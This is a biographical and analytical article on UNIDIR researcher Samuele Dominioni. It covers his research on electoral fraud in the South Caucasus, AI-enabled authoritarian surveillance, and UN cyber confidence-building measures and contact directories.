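# Samuele Dominioni: from political history to cyber and AI security at UNIDIR

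## Career and present post

Samuele Dominioni is a Senior Researcher in the Security and Technology Programme of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. He works on how states deal with one another over hacking, sabotage and spying through computer networks. His UNIDIR staff page, *Samuele Dominioni*, lists his specialities as cyber diplomacy, cyber capacity-building and confidence-building measures in cyberspace. His doctorate was about electoral fraud in the South Caucasus (Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan), and he published on that region before he took up cybersecurity at a think tank in Milan.

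Cyber diplomacy is diplomacy applied to digital networks. Governments argue over which targets should be off limits and how existing international law applies, and they try to agree on whom to call when an attack seems to come from another state's territory. UN documents use the term "information and communications technologies", or ICT, where most people say "cyber". Capacity-building means helping states that lack the staff, laws or technical teams to take part.

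A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that states agree on, usually voluntarily, to reduce misunderstanding and tension between them. It helps each government know more about the others and find out more quickly, though it removes no weapons. Suppose the power fails in one country and the first traces point to servers across the border. Those servers might belong to the neighbour's army, a criminal gang, or a blameless firm that a third state has hacked. If officials on both sides already know whom to call, the neighbour can give its account before anyone retaliates. In *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, Dominioni (2023) explains that a misreading can lead to rapid escalation because malicious cyber activity often crosses borders, it takes place in an opaque environment, and the perpetrators are hard to identify.

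A list of contacts is only one kind of confidence-building measure (CBM). *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study from the European think tank interface, includes regional examples such as sharing national cybersecurity strategies, exchanging views on threats, and holding joint workshops with the private companies that own and run much of the infrastructure. According to the peacebuilding series Accord, CBMs are part of a larger set of UN recommendations that also covers international law, norms of conduct and capacity-building. Diplomats call this set the framework for responsible state behaviour, and most of Dominioni's UN work falls within it.

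### UNIDIR and who pays for its cyber work

UNIDIR dates from 1980, according to the Geneva Internet Platform. It is an autonomous institute within the UN that does research and gives advice but does not negotiate on anyone's behalf. UNIDIR's *Roundup Outlook 2026* (2026) describes programmes on weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms, space security, and security and technology. Dominioni works in the last of these. The programme's page, UNIDIR's *Security and Technology*, lists subjects including cyber, artificial intelligence (AI), lethal autonomous weapon systems and uncrewed systems. Cyber is one of several lines of work in the programme and has its own staff and donors.

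UNIDIR gets most of its money from voluntary contributions, and research like Dominioni's depends on these donors. The UN also pays the institute a subvention, which the General Assembly raised in late 2021, but according to a United Nations report on the institute, it covers only the director, one other senior administrative officer, and some briefings and events.

The acknowledgements in Dominioni's 2023 report list the cyber workstream's sponsors as the governments of Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, plus Microsoft. The report's web page, which lists supporters of the study, adds Norway and omits Czechia, Italy and the United Kingdom. UNIDIR does not explain the difference, but perhaps the first list is for the workstream and the second for the single study. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) lists the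 funders of the whole programme, which include the Republic of Korea and Norway but not France.

The Republic of Korea is the only non-European government on these lists, and Microsoft is the only company. Microsoft's inclusion matters a little to readers of the cyber studies, because the company has a commercial stake in how states agree to behave in cyberspace and its staff also speak at UNIDIR's events. The 2023 report carries the usual disclaimer that its views are the author's and not necessarily those of UNIDIR or its sponsors.

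### From Florence to Milan

The University of Bonn's *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to 2017, is the best-dated record of Dominioni's early career. It starts with his master's degree in international relations and European studies at the University of Florence, which he began in September 2008 and finished with top marks in April 2011.

In February 2013 he started a doctorate in international relations and political history, a double degree from Sciences Po in Paris and the IMT School for Advanced Studies in Lucca. His supervisors were Bertrand Badie, a French scholar of international relations, and Leonardo Morlino, an Italian political scientist who works on democratisation. In his thesis, *The International Dimensions of Electoral Frauds and Electoral Malpractices. The South Caucasus*, he examined whether politicians under Western pressure to democratise learn new ways of rigging a vote.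 He defended it on 19 December 2016.

For the research, he spent April and May 2015 as a visiting researcher at Ivane Javakhishvili University in Tbilisi, Georgia. From September to December that year, he was a visiting scholar in the political science department of Columbia University in New York.

From July to November 2016, with his thesis nearly done, Dominioni was a research fellow on CASCADE, a project on the Caucasus funded by the European Commission, and worked between Paris, Tbilisi and Yerevan. In October 2016, while still on CASCADE, he began a year in Rome with Making Identity Count, a research project on national identity. In March and April 2017, having studied election fraud for four years, he went to Armenia as an international election observer for the human rights and elections office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

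In June 2017 he moved to the University of Bonn as a postdoctoral researcher in comparative research on democracies. That July he returned to Tbilisi, this time to the Georgian Foundation for Strategy and International Studies, for interviews and archival work. His former department's online profile, *Dr. Samuele Dominioni*, dates the Bonn post to 2017–2018.

His CV lists work in London in November 2011 as an election expert for the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The year is almost certainly wrong and looks like a typing error for 2017. The CV is in reverse chronological order, and this entry is near the top, above jobs from the summer of 2017. The University of Bonn's *Schriftenverzeichnis*, his list of writings from the same period, also includes a report for the Venice Commission on the misuse of administrative resources in elections, dated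 November 2017.

His staff page lists consultancy on projects supported by the Council of Europe and the European Commission, without dates or subjects. Some of this was probably his election work. Besides the Venice Commission report, he wrote a European Commission working paper with Laure Delcour in October 2016, on economic integration projects in the South Caucasus. He may have done more consultancy later, on cybersecurity or other subjects, but the datable work is about politics in the post-Soviet region.

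In April 2018 he joined the Istituto per gli Studi di Politica Internazionale (ISPI), a foreign-policy institute in Milan, as a research fellow. ISPI had already published two of his pieces while he was a doctoral student, one on Moscow in September 2014 and a commentary on the Turkish election in July 2015.

Dominioni changed fields at ISPI, though it is hard to say exactly when. The Bonn profile, which already records his move to Milan, still lists his interests as electoral fraud and representative institutions in undemocratic regimes, above all in the South Caucasus. UNIDIR's staff page, written later, places him at ISPI's Centre on Cybersecurity and does not mention elections. Neither page says when he joined the centre, which was practical and rather official in character. According to *Fabio Rugge*, a note by the publisher Ledizioni on the centre's head, ISPI ran it in partnership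 with Leonardo, the Italian defence and aerospace company, and Rugge was a diplomat who had served in Italy's delegation to NATO and in the prime minister's office. A political scientist there would have approached cybersecurity primarily as a matter of foreign policy rather than engineering.

Some institutions feature in both halves of his career. The OSCE, for which he observed the Armenian election, also runs a network of national contacts for cyber incidents, and the Council of Europe runs one for cybercrime. Both were among the ten networks he later examined at UNIDIR.

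### At UNIDIR

No source gives the date Dominioni joined UNIDIR. It is missing from his staff page and from IDSF's *Speaker Profile*, an undated biography from a digital security conference that lists him as "Researcher (Cyber)". The earliest evidence of him at the institute is in the method notes to his 2023 report on points of contact, the officials whom states can reach directly about a serious incident. The project drew on ten interviews with experts and practitioners between March and June 2022. He is the report's only author, so he had most likely arrived by then, but the notes don't list the interviewers, and a colleague could have started the project before him. If he was at UNIDIR by March 2022, he had spent just under four years at ISPI.

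UNIDIR promoted Dominioni to Senior Researcher between December 2024 and May 2026, but has not published the exact date. He is listed as a researcher in the 2023 report and in the programme for a UN side event of 5 December 2024, UNIDIR's *Unpacking the AI-cyber nexus in malicious ICT activities* (2024), and as a Senior Researcher in his programme's team list of May 2026. He was one of four Senior Researchers among the thirty-four people on that list, which includes fellows, graduate trainees and assistants.

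The staff page describes his job as supporting "multilateral processes, Member States and regional organizations". He does this through policy research, briefings, workshops and seminars. The most important process during his first years at UNIDIR was the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) on ICT security, a UN negotiating group open to every member state, which sat from 2021 to 2025. A permanent forum called the Global Mechanism succeeded it in 2026, and UNIDIR also runs side events there (UNIDIR, 2026).

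The December 2024 event is a fair example of how research reaches negotiators. UNIDIR had finished a study of how AI changes both attack and defence in cyber operations, and it invited delegations to a lunchtime event at UN headquarters in New York, on the margins of the OEWG. Dominioni and the head of his programme spoke alongside diplomats from El Salvador and the Republic of Korea and a government affairs manager from Microsoft. Delegates had ninety minutes to question the experts and discuss what to do about the risks, without having to negotiate a text. Member states can also inform the research. For the 2023 report, UNIDIR surveyed all of them on what sort of contact directory they wanted, and Dominioni turned the answers into recommendations for the OEWG.

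The staff page does not list AI among his areas of expertise. He has written and spoken about it, as the New York event shows, but he approached it through cybersecurity, as a tool for attackers and defenders.

### Colleagues

Dominioni's most frequent co-author is Giacomo Persi Paoli, for years the head of the Security and Technology Programme. According to his UNIDIR profile, Persi Paoli served for 14 years as a warfare officer in the Italian Navy, took a doctorate in economics in Rome, and then led defence and security research on science and technology at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation. The two men's latest joint book is the edited volume *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (June 2026).

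It is doubtful that Persi Paoli still works at UNIDIR. In June 2026 an interview on UNIDIR's website about its new AI centre still introduced him as head of programme. In late August the institute put up a profile, *Francesca Bosco*, which gives Bosco's title as Deputy Head of Programme and Acting Head. She specialises in cybersecurity and digital resilience and had earlier worked at the World Economic Forum and the UN's crime and justice research institute. UNIDIR also advertised for a permanent head, with a deadline of 20 September 2026. By late November *Join our team*, UNIDIR's list of openings, no longer included the post, and the programme was looking for two AI researchers. UNIDIR may have chosen a head, but it had not named anyone. The head assigns the work and supervises the research on cybersecurity and AI, so the choice will affect what Dominioni does next.

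Readers are most likely to confuse Dominioni's work with that of Ioana Puscas, a Senior Researcher in the same programme who works on AI. Both often write about confidence-building, but his publications concern cyberspace, while she wrote the institute's main studies of confidence-building measures for military AI.

In his 2023 cyber report, Dominioni thanked five UNIDIR colleagues besides Persi Paoli. Three were still in the programme in May 2026: Andraz Kastelic as a Senior Researcher, Moliehi Makumane as a Researcher and Wenting He as an Associate Researcher. The other two, Alisha Anand and Harry Deng, were no longer on the team list. Dominioni also thanked three officials of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the part of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament talks. The office keeps two of the ten contact directories in his study.

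## Research on elections and authoritarian rule

Dominioni's early research is about governments that hold elections and cheat in them. Political scientists call many of these governments hybrid regimes. In *Consolidating a hybrid regime* (2014), a paper on Georgia under Presidents Eduard Shevardnadze and Mikheil Saakashvili, he used a definition by Leonardo Morlino, one of his doctoral supervisors. Under this definition, a hybrid regime has lost some essential feature of the system it grew out of but lacks others that would make it fully democratic or fully authoritarian. Dominioni also started from a 2002 observation by Thomas Carothers, an American scholar of democracy promotion, that many countries supposedly "in transition" had settled between democracy and autocracy. Dominioni wanted to know how leaders in such countries hold on to power.

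### How rulers learn to rig elections

His doctoral dissertation, *The International Dimensions of Electoral Frauds and Electoral Malpractices. The South Caucasus* (2016), is free to read in the online repository of the IMT School in Lucca. Nearly every country adopted international standards for elections after the Cold War, but 25 years later many governments were still rigging elections. Dominioni thought researchers had paid too little attention to foreign influences, and he studied two of them, Western pressure to democratise and what he calls socialisation, in which the authorities of one country learn methods of fraud from those of another.

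Dominioni argues that a government under Western pressure changes how it runs elections. Some of the changes improve the formal management of the vote, but the authorities also alter their methods of cheating to escape Western criticism, drawing on what worked and what failed elsewhere. The elections may therefore look cleaner without being any fairer. He concludes from Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan that the more pressure a regime is under, the more its methods change.

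In 2017 Dominioni published a chapter on the same three countries in Garnett and Zavadskaya's *Electoral Integrity and Political Regimes*. Its title in the printed book is "Do Methods of Fraud and Electoral Malpractice Evolve? Innovation and Learning Mechanisms", but the University of Bonn's *List of publications* has "Western Leverage" in place of "Innovation".

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way use "leverage" to mean a government's vulnerability to outside pressure to democratise. A small state that needs Western loans has more to lose from a damning observers' report than a state with oil to sell. By that reasoning, Azerbaijan is clearly the low-leverage case of the three, and Georgia, which courted the EU and NATO, is the high-leverage one. Levitsky and Way distinguish leverage from linkage, the extent of a country's economic, social and political ties to the West,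 and they expect pressure to produce few democracies where those ties are weak. Dominioni's argument fits that situation well, since the pressure is strong enough to make rulers care how an election looks but too weak to make them risk losing it.

Rulers can also move their cheating to many other parts of an election. If observers film an official stuffing a ballot box, the authorities can buy transparent boxes before the next election and pressure public employees instead, or keep a serious challenger off the ballot months before any observer arrives. In their introduction to the 2017 volume, Zavadskaya and Garnett describe an election as a cycle of eleven steps, and voting day is only one of them. They also cite the political scientist Sarah Birch, who divides malpractice into manipulation of the rules, of voters' choices and of the administration of the vote.

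*Learning to Rig Elections*, a conference paper by Dominioni, examines whether rulers learn non-democratic practices from one another, which similarities between countries alone would not prove. He uses a method from Bank and Edel (2015) that starts with a practice, such as a technique of fraud, and traces its causes backwards to see whether learning explains it. He compares the order of events in three countries since their independence, using election observers' reports, newspaper articles and interviews he conducted in person. He reports cases in which incumbents learned new techniques from each other to avoid defeat, and he thinks this learning did much to sustain non-democratic practices in the region.

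Three countries are a small sample, but they are useful to compare because all three came out of the Soviet Union and share much of their background. Each has also held many elections, which allows comparison over time as well as between countries. It is harder to tell whether one government learned a trick from another, because two governments that face the same observers with the same checklist may come up with it independently. If Armenia adopts a method two years after Georgia, the dates are consistent with copying but don't prove it, and the officials who could confirm it have little reason to do so in an interview.

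Dominioni counts lessons from both good and bad examples, so a government can count as learning from its neighbour whether it copies it or does the opposite. Almost any change could then pass as learning unless the researcher can trace in detail how the neighbour's example led to it. Countries under heavy Western pressure also tend to receive more observers, who write longer reports, so some of the apparent change in methods could be better record-keeping. The three cases can establish that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is elsewhere or how much fraud it explains.

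Work by Zavadskaya and Garnett offers some independent support for looking beyond domestic politics. They find that more democratic countries generally run better elections, but that this relationship nearly vanishes among authoritarian regimes. Something other than the degree of authoritarianism must explain the differences among those regimes, and foreign pressure is one possibility.

Ekman (2026) describes how the Georgian Dream government in Georgia combined pro-EU signalling with selective reform, a strategy Ekman calls "declarative Europeanisation". This is close to Dominioni's idea of formal improvement as cover. In *Georgia's 2024 Election Subversion Campaign* (2025), a master's thesis at Central European University, Beraia finds that the ruling party combined conventional fraud with newer methods in the 2024 parliamentary election. If so, "evolve" is slightly misleading, since the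 old techniques survived alongside the new ones.

Two shorter works from the same period deal with related questions. The Venice Commission paper of November 2017 is about the misuse of administrative resources, meaning the staff, money, vehicles, buildings and broadcasters that belong to the state. This abuse is hard to police because it can look like ordinary government. For example, observers can't easily tell whether a rise in pensions a month before polling day is a bribe or a policy.

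In their working paper, Dominioni and Laure Delcour examine whether regional economic projects were dividing the South Caucasus or renewing cooperation in it. When the paper appeared in October 2016, Armenia had joined the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union, Georgia had a free-trade agreement with the EU, and Azerbaijan had joined neither. The paper probably came out of CASCADE, which Delcour coordinated while Dominioni was a fellow there. According to CASCADE's *Final Report Summary*, part of the project mapped the region's ties with outside powers and international organisations. Those ties also affect Western leverage, because a government with another patron has less to fear from Western disapproval.

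### Azerbaijan's constitutional referendum

In 2017 Dominioni published "The Mechanism of Direct Democracy in Authoritarian Countries", an article about Azerbaijan's constitutional referendum of 26 September 2016, in *Demokratizatsiya*, a peer-reviewed journal on post-Soviet politics. The puzzle is why a president who already dominates parliament and the courts would hold a referendum.

According to EMDS, an Azerbaijani election-monitoring group, President Ilham Aliyev sent the proposed constitutional amendments to the Constitutional Court on 18 July, the court approved them on 25 July, and a day later he set the vote for the earliest date the law allowed. The 29 amendments included lengthening the presidential term from five years to seven and creating the office of first vice-president, which Aliyev later gave to his wife. The election commission announced a turnout of over 63 percent,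 far above the 25 percent needed for the vote to be valid, and exit polls suggested that nearly 90 percent of voters had backed every amendment, as World Politics Review (2016) reported.

*Referendums and Autocratization* covers every constitutional referendum in the post-Soviet autocracies up to 2017, with Azerbaijan and Tajikistan as detailed cases. Leaders hold these votes partly for legal reasons. Azerbaijan's constitution allows changes to its text only by referendum, so a president who wants a longer term has to hold one or openly break the rules. Leaders also benefit from asking voters to approve weaker parliamentary oversight or less accountable institutions, because critics must then argue with the electorate as well as with the president. Whether leaders choose this route depends on the constitution and the party system, especially on how far one party dominates.

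A referendum also has advantages for the government that an ordinary election lacks, because the opposition has no rival candidate to rally around and the government writes the question. A high official turnout shows wavering members of the elite that local officials can still mobilize voters, or at least produce the turnout figures. This may have mattered in 2016, when the economy was in trouble. Freedom House's *Azerbaijan* describes the referendum as a successful consolidation of Aliyev's rule and lowers the country's rating for national democratic governance from 1.25 to 1.00, partly because of the amendments.

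Azerbaijan's leader had little chance of losing, so the case can show why a secure autocrat holds a vote, but not whether a less secure one should. Turkey in 2017 and Russia in 2020 also held constitutional votes, which *Direct Democracy Integrity in Modern Authoritarian Systems* (Kersting, Zavadskaya and Magne, 2023) measured against standards of fair procedure. Referendums have become more frequent as democracy has declined, but Brookings' *Populist and authoritarian referendums* warns that people often assert a link between the two without examining it, and that it isn't clear how well referendums serve illiberal leaders.

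### From ballots to surveillance

Dominioni was publishing on technology by 2019, when a volume from ISPI and the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, included his chapter "Will Authoritarian Regimes Lead in the Technological Race?". In April 2020 he and Fabio Rugge, the head of ISPI's cybersecurity centre, edited a dossier on how states' policies fragment the internet. His fullest treatment of technology under authoritarian rule is "Panopticon 2.0? AI Enabled Surveillance Practices in Authoritarian Regimes", a chapter in Rugge's *AI in the Age of Cyber-Disorder* (2020). Like his earlier research on fraud, it examines how rulers who fear losing power try to keep it, in this case by using AI and data.

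Dominioni uses the sociologist David Lyon's definition of surveillance as systematic and routine attention to personal details to influence, manage, protect or direct people. He acknowledges that democracies do this too. To distinguish kinds of surveillance, he draws on Marlies Glasius and Marcus Michaelsen, who call a practice illiberal if it violates a person's autonomy and dignity, and authoritarian if it sabotages accountability and so threatens the democratic process.

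Dominioni uses the term "Panopticon 2.0" for a digital version of the Panopticon, a circular prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. The inspectors sit hidden at the centre, so prisoners in the cells around the edge never know when someone is watching and have to behave all the time. The French philosopher Michel Foucault saw the prison as a model of modern power, in which people end up disciplining themselves. Dominioni's main example is China's Social Credit System, which he describes as using AI to collect, analyse and assess citizens' behaviour. This is a poor example, because in practice the system has consisted largely of blacklists and business regulation, with little AI. He also names Russia and Saudi Arabia as users of AI for mass surveillance, but gives no detail.

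Dominioni argues that AI appeals to authoritarian rulers because their regimes are weaker than they look. Drawing on the political scientist Andreas Schedler, he says autocrats face two uncertainties: they must prevent threats to their power, and they can never be sure how well they are doing it. The threats have also changed. He cites figures from Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz showing that coups accounted for more than half of dictators' falls in the 1960s and mass revolts for 5 percent. By the 2010s, coups accounted for 7 percent and revolts for 25 percent. Rulers now have to watch the whole population rather than a few generals, and AI is useful for this.

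Dominioni's dissertation describes how governments learned fraud from one another. His 2020 chapter cites Valerie Bunce and Sharon Wolchik, who showed that opposition movements in different countries also share techniques, in their case for beating dictators even in badly rigged elections. This makes information dangerous to rulers, and Dominioni thinks surveillance helps them by strengthening what Levitsky and Way call organisational power, roughly the strength of the coercive apparatus and the ruling party. Incumbents who lacked this power fell, as in Georgia in 2003 and Armenia in 2018.

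Dominioni doesn't discuss one difficulty in the argument. If people know the state is watching, they hide what they think, so the Panopticon may prevent protests while leaving the ruler as ignorant as before about who would join one. Surveillance clearly helps with the first of Schedler's uncertainties, but it could make the second worse.

The evidence in the chapter is mostly statistical. Dominioni starts from an index in which Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. He updates the total to 78, but the countries in his table add up to 76: 20 liberal democracies, 25 electoral democracies and 31 autocracies. Since 45 of the 76 are classed as democracies, having the technology can't be what sets autocracies apart. Some of the labels are doubtful. Morocco, whose king holds real power, is listed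 as an electoral democracy. Of the three countries in his dissertation, Georgia is listed as an electoral democracy and Armenia as an autocracy, while Azerbaijan is missing.

Dominioni's case has to rest on how governments use AI surveillance. He plots Freedom House's scores for political rights and civil liberties against its scores for violations of internet users' rights, and finds the worst results among non-democracies with AI surveillance. The exceptions are Cuba and Sudan, which score badly but have no reported AI surveillance programme. However, the score for violations of users' rights already includes surveillance, so the pattern is partly built into the measure. The comparison shows that repressive states also repress people online, but not how much AI adds to that repression.

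### The argument about missing rules

The chapter is most distinctive in linking surveillance at home to diplomacy abroad. In 1998 Russia proposed a UN resolution on information threats, with a ban on information weapons that would cover even propaganda. The United States saw this as a danger to free expression. The compromise was a series of expert groups, which made some progress until the 2017 group failed to agree on a report. In 2018 the General Assembly set up both a new expert group, backed by the United States, and the first open-ended working group (OEWG), backed by Russia.

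Dominioni argues that this disorder suits authoritarian governments. States that want national sovereignty over information are also likely to be more open to censorship and monitoring, and without shared norms they face few political consequences for it. He cites the vote on the American-backed group, which passed by 138 votes to 12. Ten of the twelve opponents were authoritarian, among them China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and all twelve voted for the Russian-backed OEWG. He saw the two rival groups as a sign of fragmentation. He later joined UNIDIR, where he supported that OEWG's successor for several years.

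The vote is weak evidence for a claim about surveillance, because a government might oppose an expert group if it dislikes the sponsor or wants a forum where every state has a seat. Some rules also existed already. Dominioni records in his own footnotes that the UN experts agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace, and that in 2015 they adopted eleven voluntary norms, some of which echo human rights protections. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects privacy. Weak enforcement seems to describe the problem better than missing rules, and new norms would suffer from it too.

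Dominioni implies a remedy in the chapter, though he lists no recommendations. He writes that an agreed body of norms would make surveillance more politically damaging, and he mentions the G7's work on ethical guidelines for AI as one of the few international efforts. He also calls for more research on how authoritarian states share surveillance practices. This is the part of his argument closest to the dissertation, and it has the least evidence. Rugge, in the opening chapter of the same book, thinks it highly unlikely that states will agree on common principles for algorithmic warfare. Dominioni's remedy faces a similar obstacle because it needs the consent of governments that, by his account, benefit from having no rules.

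Dominioni's account of AI dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. He gives cameras, image analysis and large databases as examples and does not discuss language models. These models can now read and summarise private messages in bulk, which used to require many human readers, so the technical reasons for his concern are stronger now.

Dominioni's political forecast is harder to judge. He warned that surveillance, together with weaker Western pressure, could bring "a new season of stable and durable authoritarianisms". *Georgia* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes Georgia as a long-time hybrid regime that has recently shifted toward fuller autocracy. The decisive break came after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when the government adopted anti-Western rhetoric, attacked civil society and weakened electoral competition. This fits his forecast about fading Western influence,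 but the government used fairly traditional methods, and AI surveillance is not part of the essay's main explanation.

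## Confidence-building measures in cyberspace

Dominioni's 2020 chapter was about states failing to agree on rules. At UNIDIR, he later studied a global directory of contacts for serious cyber incidents, which states did agree on.

Because attackers hide behind other people's machines, investigators may need weeks to trace an attack, but ministers have to say something the same day.

Suppose malware stops the cranes at a port on a Friday evening, a week after a border dispute with a neighbouring country. Engineers find that the malware takes its instructions from a server at a university across the border. The port country's computer emergency response team (CERT), the technical unit that handles cyber incidents, looks up the neighbour's technical point of contact. It sends the server's address and the connection times, and asks the neighbour to save the logs and disconnect the machine. Meanwhile,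 the foreign ministry writes to the neighbour's diplomatic point of contact to say that it has blamed no one yet and would like an answer by morning. The neighbour's technicians discover that someone broke into the university's server from a third country, and pass on the logs.

The exchange gives the port country a second account of events before it decides how to respond, though it doesn't prove the neighbour innocent, because a guilty government could doctor the logs or stall. It also depends on up-to-date contact details. If the listed technician left eight months ago and nobody reads that inbox, the port country will spend the weekend waiting for a reply and may take the silence for guilt.

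### The 2023 study of contact directories

Dominioni knew of no earlier study of how such directories work, so he started by comparing ten existing ones. Four are for arms control and belong to the Arms Trade Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the UN's programme on small arms. The Council of Europe, the G7 and INTERPOL run three for cybercrime. The other three are for cybersecurity and belong to the OSCE, the Organization of American States, and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN together with Japan. He used public documents and the ten interviews held from March to June 2022, and published only totals to keep the interview answers confidential.

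Eight of the ten directories began with a formal decision. Only three oblige states to nominate a contact, generally because a binding treaty requires it. Four have dedicated budgets, three of which come from voluntary contributions. On average, two people manage each directory, usually alongside other duties. All ten exist for communication, and six also handle requests for assistance. Nine restrict access to the list, and none specifies which ministry the contact should work in.

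Interviewees most often complained of out-of-date contact details. They also described contacts who never reply, and junior officials who leave without handing over what they know. Some states lack the skills or money to set up a contact at all, and others don't care enough to try. The rarest problem Dominioni lists is a suspicious request from an unfamiliar address to change a country's entry. It could also be the most damaging, since an impostor listed as a contact would receive other states' incident reports.

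Dominioni distinguishes "vertical" directories, whose contacts mainly report to a secretariat, from "horizontal" ones, whose contacts talk to each other and may have to answer at any hour. An official who compiles an annual report on small arms is probably the wrong contact for an overnight emergency at a port.

He then surveyed governments. A letter went to every UN member state's mission in New York on 30 August 2022, and the survey stayed open until 10 March 2023. Forty-seven people from 41 states replied, and he counted one answer per state. The 41 were the Holy See, which is a UN observer, and 40 of the UN's 193 members, about a fifth. Russia and the United Kingdom answered, but the United States and China did not. Malawi, Mauritius and South Africa were the only African states to reply.

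Of the 41 states that responded, 39 thought a global directory important, and more than half of those called it essential. These figures are weaker evidence of wide support than they appear, since governments that disliked the idea had little reason to respond. The answers on design are more useful. Thirty-one states wanted both diplomatic and technical contacts. Most wanted nominations to remain voluntary and contacts to be free to use any of the UN's six official languages. They expected diplomatic contacts mainly to communicate and coordinate, and technical contacts mainly to give assistance. All 41 wanted a secretariat to maintain the directory, and most thought it should have its own staff and budget.

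Many of Dominioni's recommendations are based on failures his interviewees described. He said states should nominate an office rather than a named person, because people fall ill, take holidays and change jobs. The secretariat should send scheduled reminders to update entries, preferably to an address other than the contact's own, which may no longer work. He suggested hosting the directory on a restricted part of an existing website, such as that of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), and testing it with exercises and "ping" messages that measure how quickly a contact replies. He also wanted a clear definition of the contacts' job and better data on how often states use such directories.

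The recommendations don't always match the survey. Dominioni lists communication as the first task of technical contacts, although respondents put assistance first. He also wants the secretariat to have a clear mandate to help states build capacity, though he acknowledges that most respondents did not give it that role. He is probably right about capacity, because a state with no technical team can't nominate a useful technical contact.

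Dominioni did not assess whether the ten directories were effective, and could hardly have done so, because their secretariats often had no data on whether members used them. His "good practices" are therefore measures that the people who run directories believe help. They are plausible, but he could not show that a directory with regular tests prevents more misunderstandings than one without.

There is also little evidence that the study shaped the UN's directory. When the survey opened, states had already agreed to create one, and some delegations had proposed ping tests and exercises. The UN Secretariat separately collected the views of 27 states. The OEWG's chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, circulated his own design in January 2023 and revised it in February, and Dominioni presents much of his advice as consistent with that design. He doesn't mention the study in his later history of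 the negotiations. The study may have helped delegates with details, but the directory would almost certainly exist without it.

### How states built the directory

A UN expert group suggested exchanging national contacts in 2013, and its successor proposed a directory in 2015. Dominioni (2026) uses delegations' statements and official documents to divide what followed in the OEWG into four phases. His chapter, *Confidence-building measures*, is in the volume on the OEWG that he and Persi Paoli edited.

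In the first phase, up to August 2022, most states repeated their general support for CBMs and described their regional experience. A few wanted to discuss ping tests and exercises, but most did not pursue the idea. Some delegations worried about sovereignty and about misuse of the measures, so states agreed to create the directory and decide later how it would work.

The second phase ended in August 2023, when states adopted procedures for the directory and a first list of four global CBMs. In the third phase, states argued over nominations, message templates and costs while UNODA set up the directory. UNODA invited nominations in January 2024 and launched the directory on 9 May, when 92 states had named a contact. In June it sent the first ping test, an email asking each contact to confirm receipt within 24 hours. The test is a fair check of whether contacts read their email, but a contact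 could pass it and still be unable to help outside working hours. In July states added four more CBMs.

In the fourth phase, states broadly accepted tests and exercises and became wary of adding anything else. UNODA ran the first simulation exercise in March 2025 with UNIDIR and the UN's International Telecommunication Union. In July 2025, the OEWG's final report called for regular tests and exercises and passed the directory on to the Global Mechanism.

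The eight measures, all voluntary, ask states to:

1. nominate contacts to the directory and use it;
2. keep up dialogue with one another, regionally and globally;
3. share national strategies, policies, laws and good practice;
4. encourage opportunities to develop and practise CBMs together;
5. exchange information on partnerships that strengthen ICT security;
6. hold regular seminars, workshops and training;
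7. exchange information on protecting critical infrastructure;
8. strengthen cooperation with the private sector.

At the Global Mechanism in July 2026, South Africa described these measures as simple steps that states take every day to a greater or lesser degree, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. South Africa meant this as encouragement, but it is also a weakness, because a government can honour most of the measures by carrying on as before. Only the first measure created something new.

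### Why some proposals survived

Dominioni's most interesting finding is that negotiators made progress by tying contested proposals to something states had already agreed on, which he calls anchoring. Delegations proposed ping tests and exercises in the first phase, but the proposals won little support. Once states had agreed on the directory, Dominioni writes, the same proposals came back as ways of making it work and met much less resistance. A state that objects to a UN cyber exercise in the abstract may accept one that checks whether the contacts in the directory answer their email.

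Similarly, Ghana, Colombia and Mexico were among the states that explored a separate CBM on technical cooperation between national CERTs, but the idea ended up mainly in the text about the directory.

Timing could explain some of this. A ping test makes little sense before there is a list to test, and by 2024 delegates had had two more years to get used to the idea. Dominioni's view that the details would have been harder to discuss without the directory is reasonable, but there is no second negotiation to compare it with. Attaching a proposal to the directory also did not always get it accepted. Some delegations wanted to add real-time information sharing and a way of settling disputes, and others objected. States also resisted mandatory message templates, although these closely fit the directory's purpose. The link to the directory seems to have helped only proposals that left each government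 free to decide what to say.

This fits the two reasons Dominioni gives for the failures. States disliked measures they saw as intrusive, and once they had a list they preferred to carry it out rather than lengthen it. The proposals that did not become global CBMs include:

- transparency about states' own cyber capabilities;
- a council to attribute attacks, which Ghana raised;
- an agreed glossary of ICT terms, which became a softer invitation to share national definitions;
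- a separate measure on disclosing software vulnerabilities;
- measures on supply chains and market access, which Iran and Russia supported and the United States and United Kingdom opposed;
- dedicated contacts in private companies;
- measures with a specific focus on gender.

Vulnerability disclosure is an exception because China, the Netherlands, Czechia and Singapore all supported it, so rivalry between blocs can't easily explain why it failed as a CBM. Negotiators did include more detailed guidance on it in the norms part of the talks, so reluctance to extend the list of CBMs is a better explanation here than hostility to the idea.

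Dominioni also counted how often delegations spoke about CBMs. China spoke 20 times, Iran 19 and the United States nine. China had not answered his 2023 survey, so the later chapter gives a better idea of what the larger powers wanted. However, it relies on public statements, and delegations rarely attacked one another's proposals openly. More often they set an unwelcome idea aside for future consideration, so it is difficult to tell from the record who blocked it.

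### The directory under the Global Mechanism

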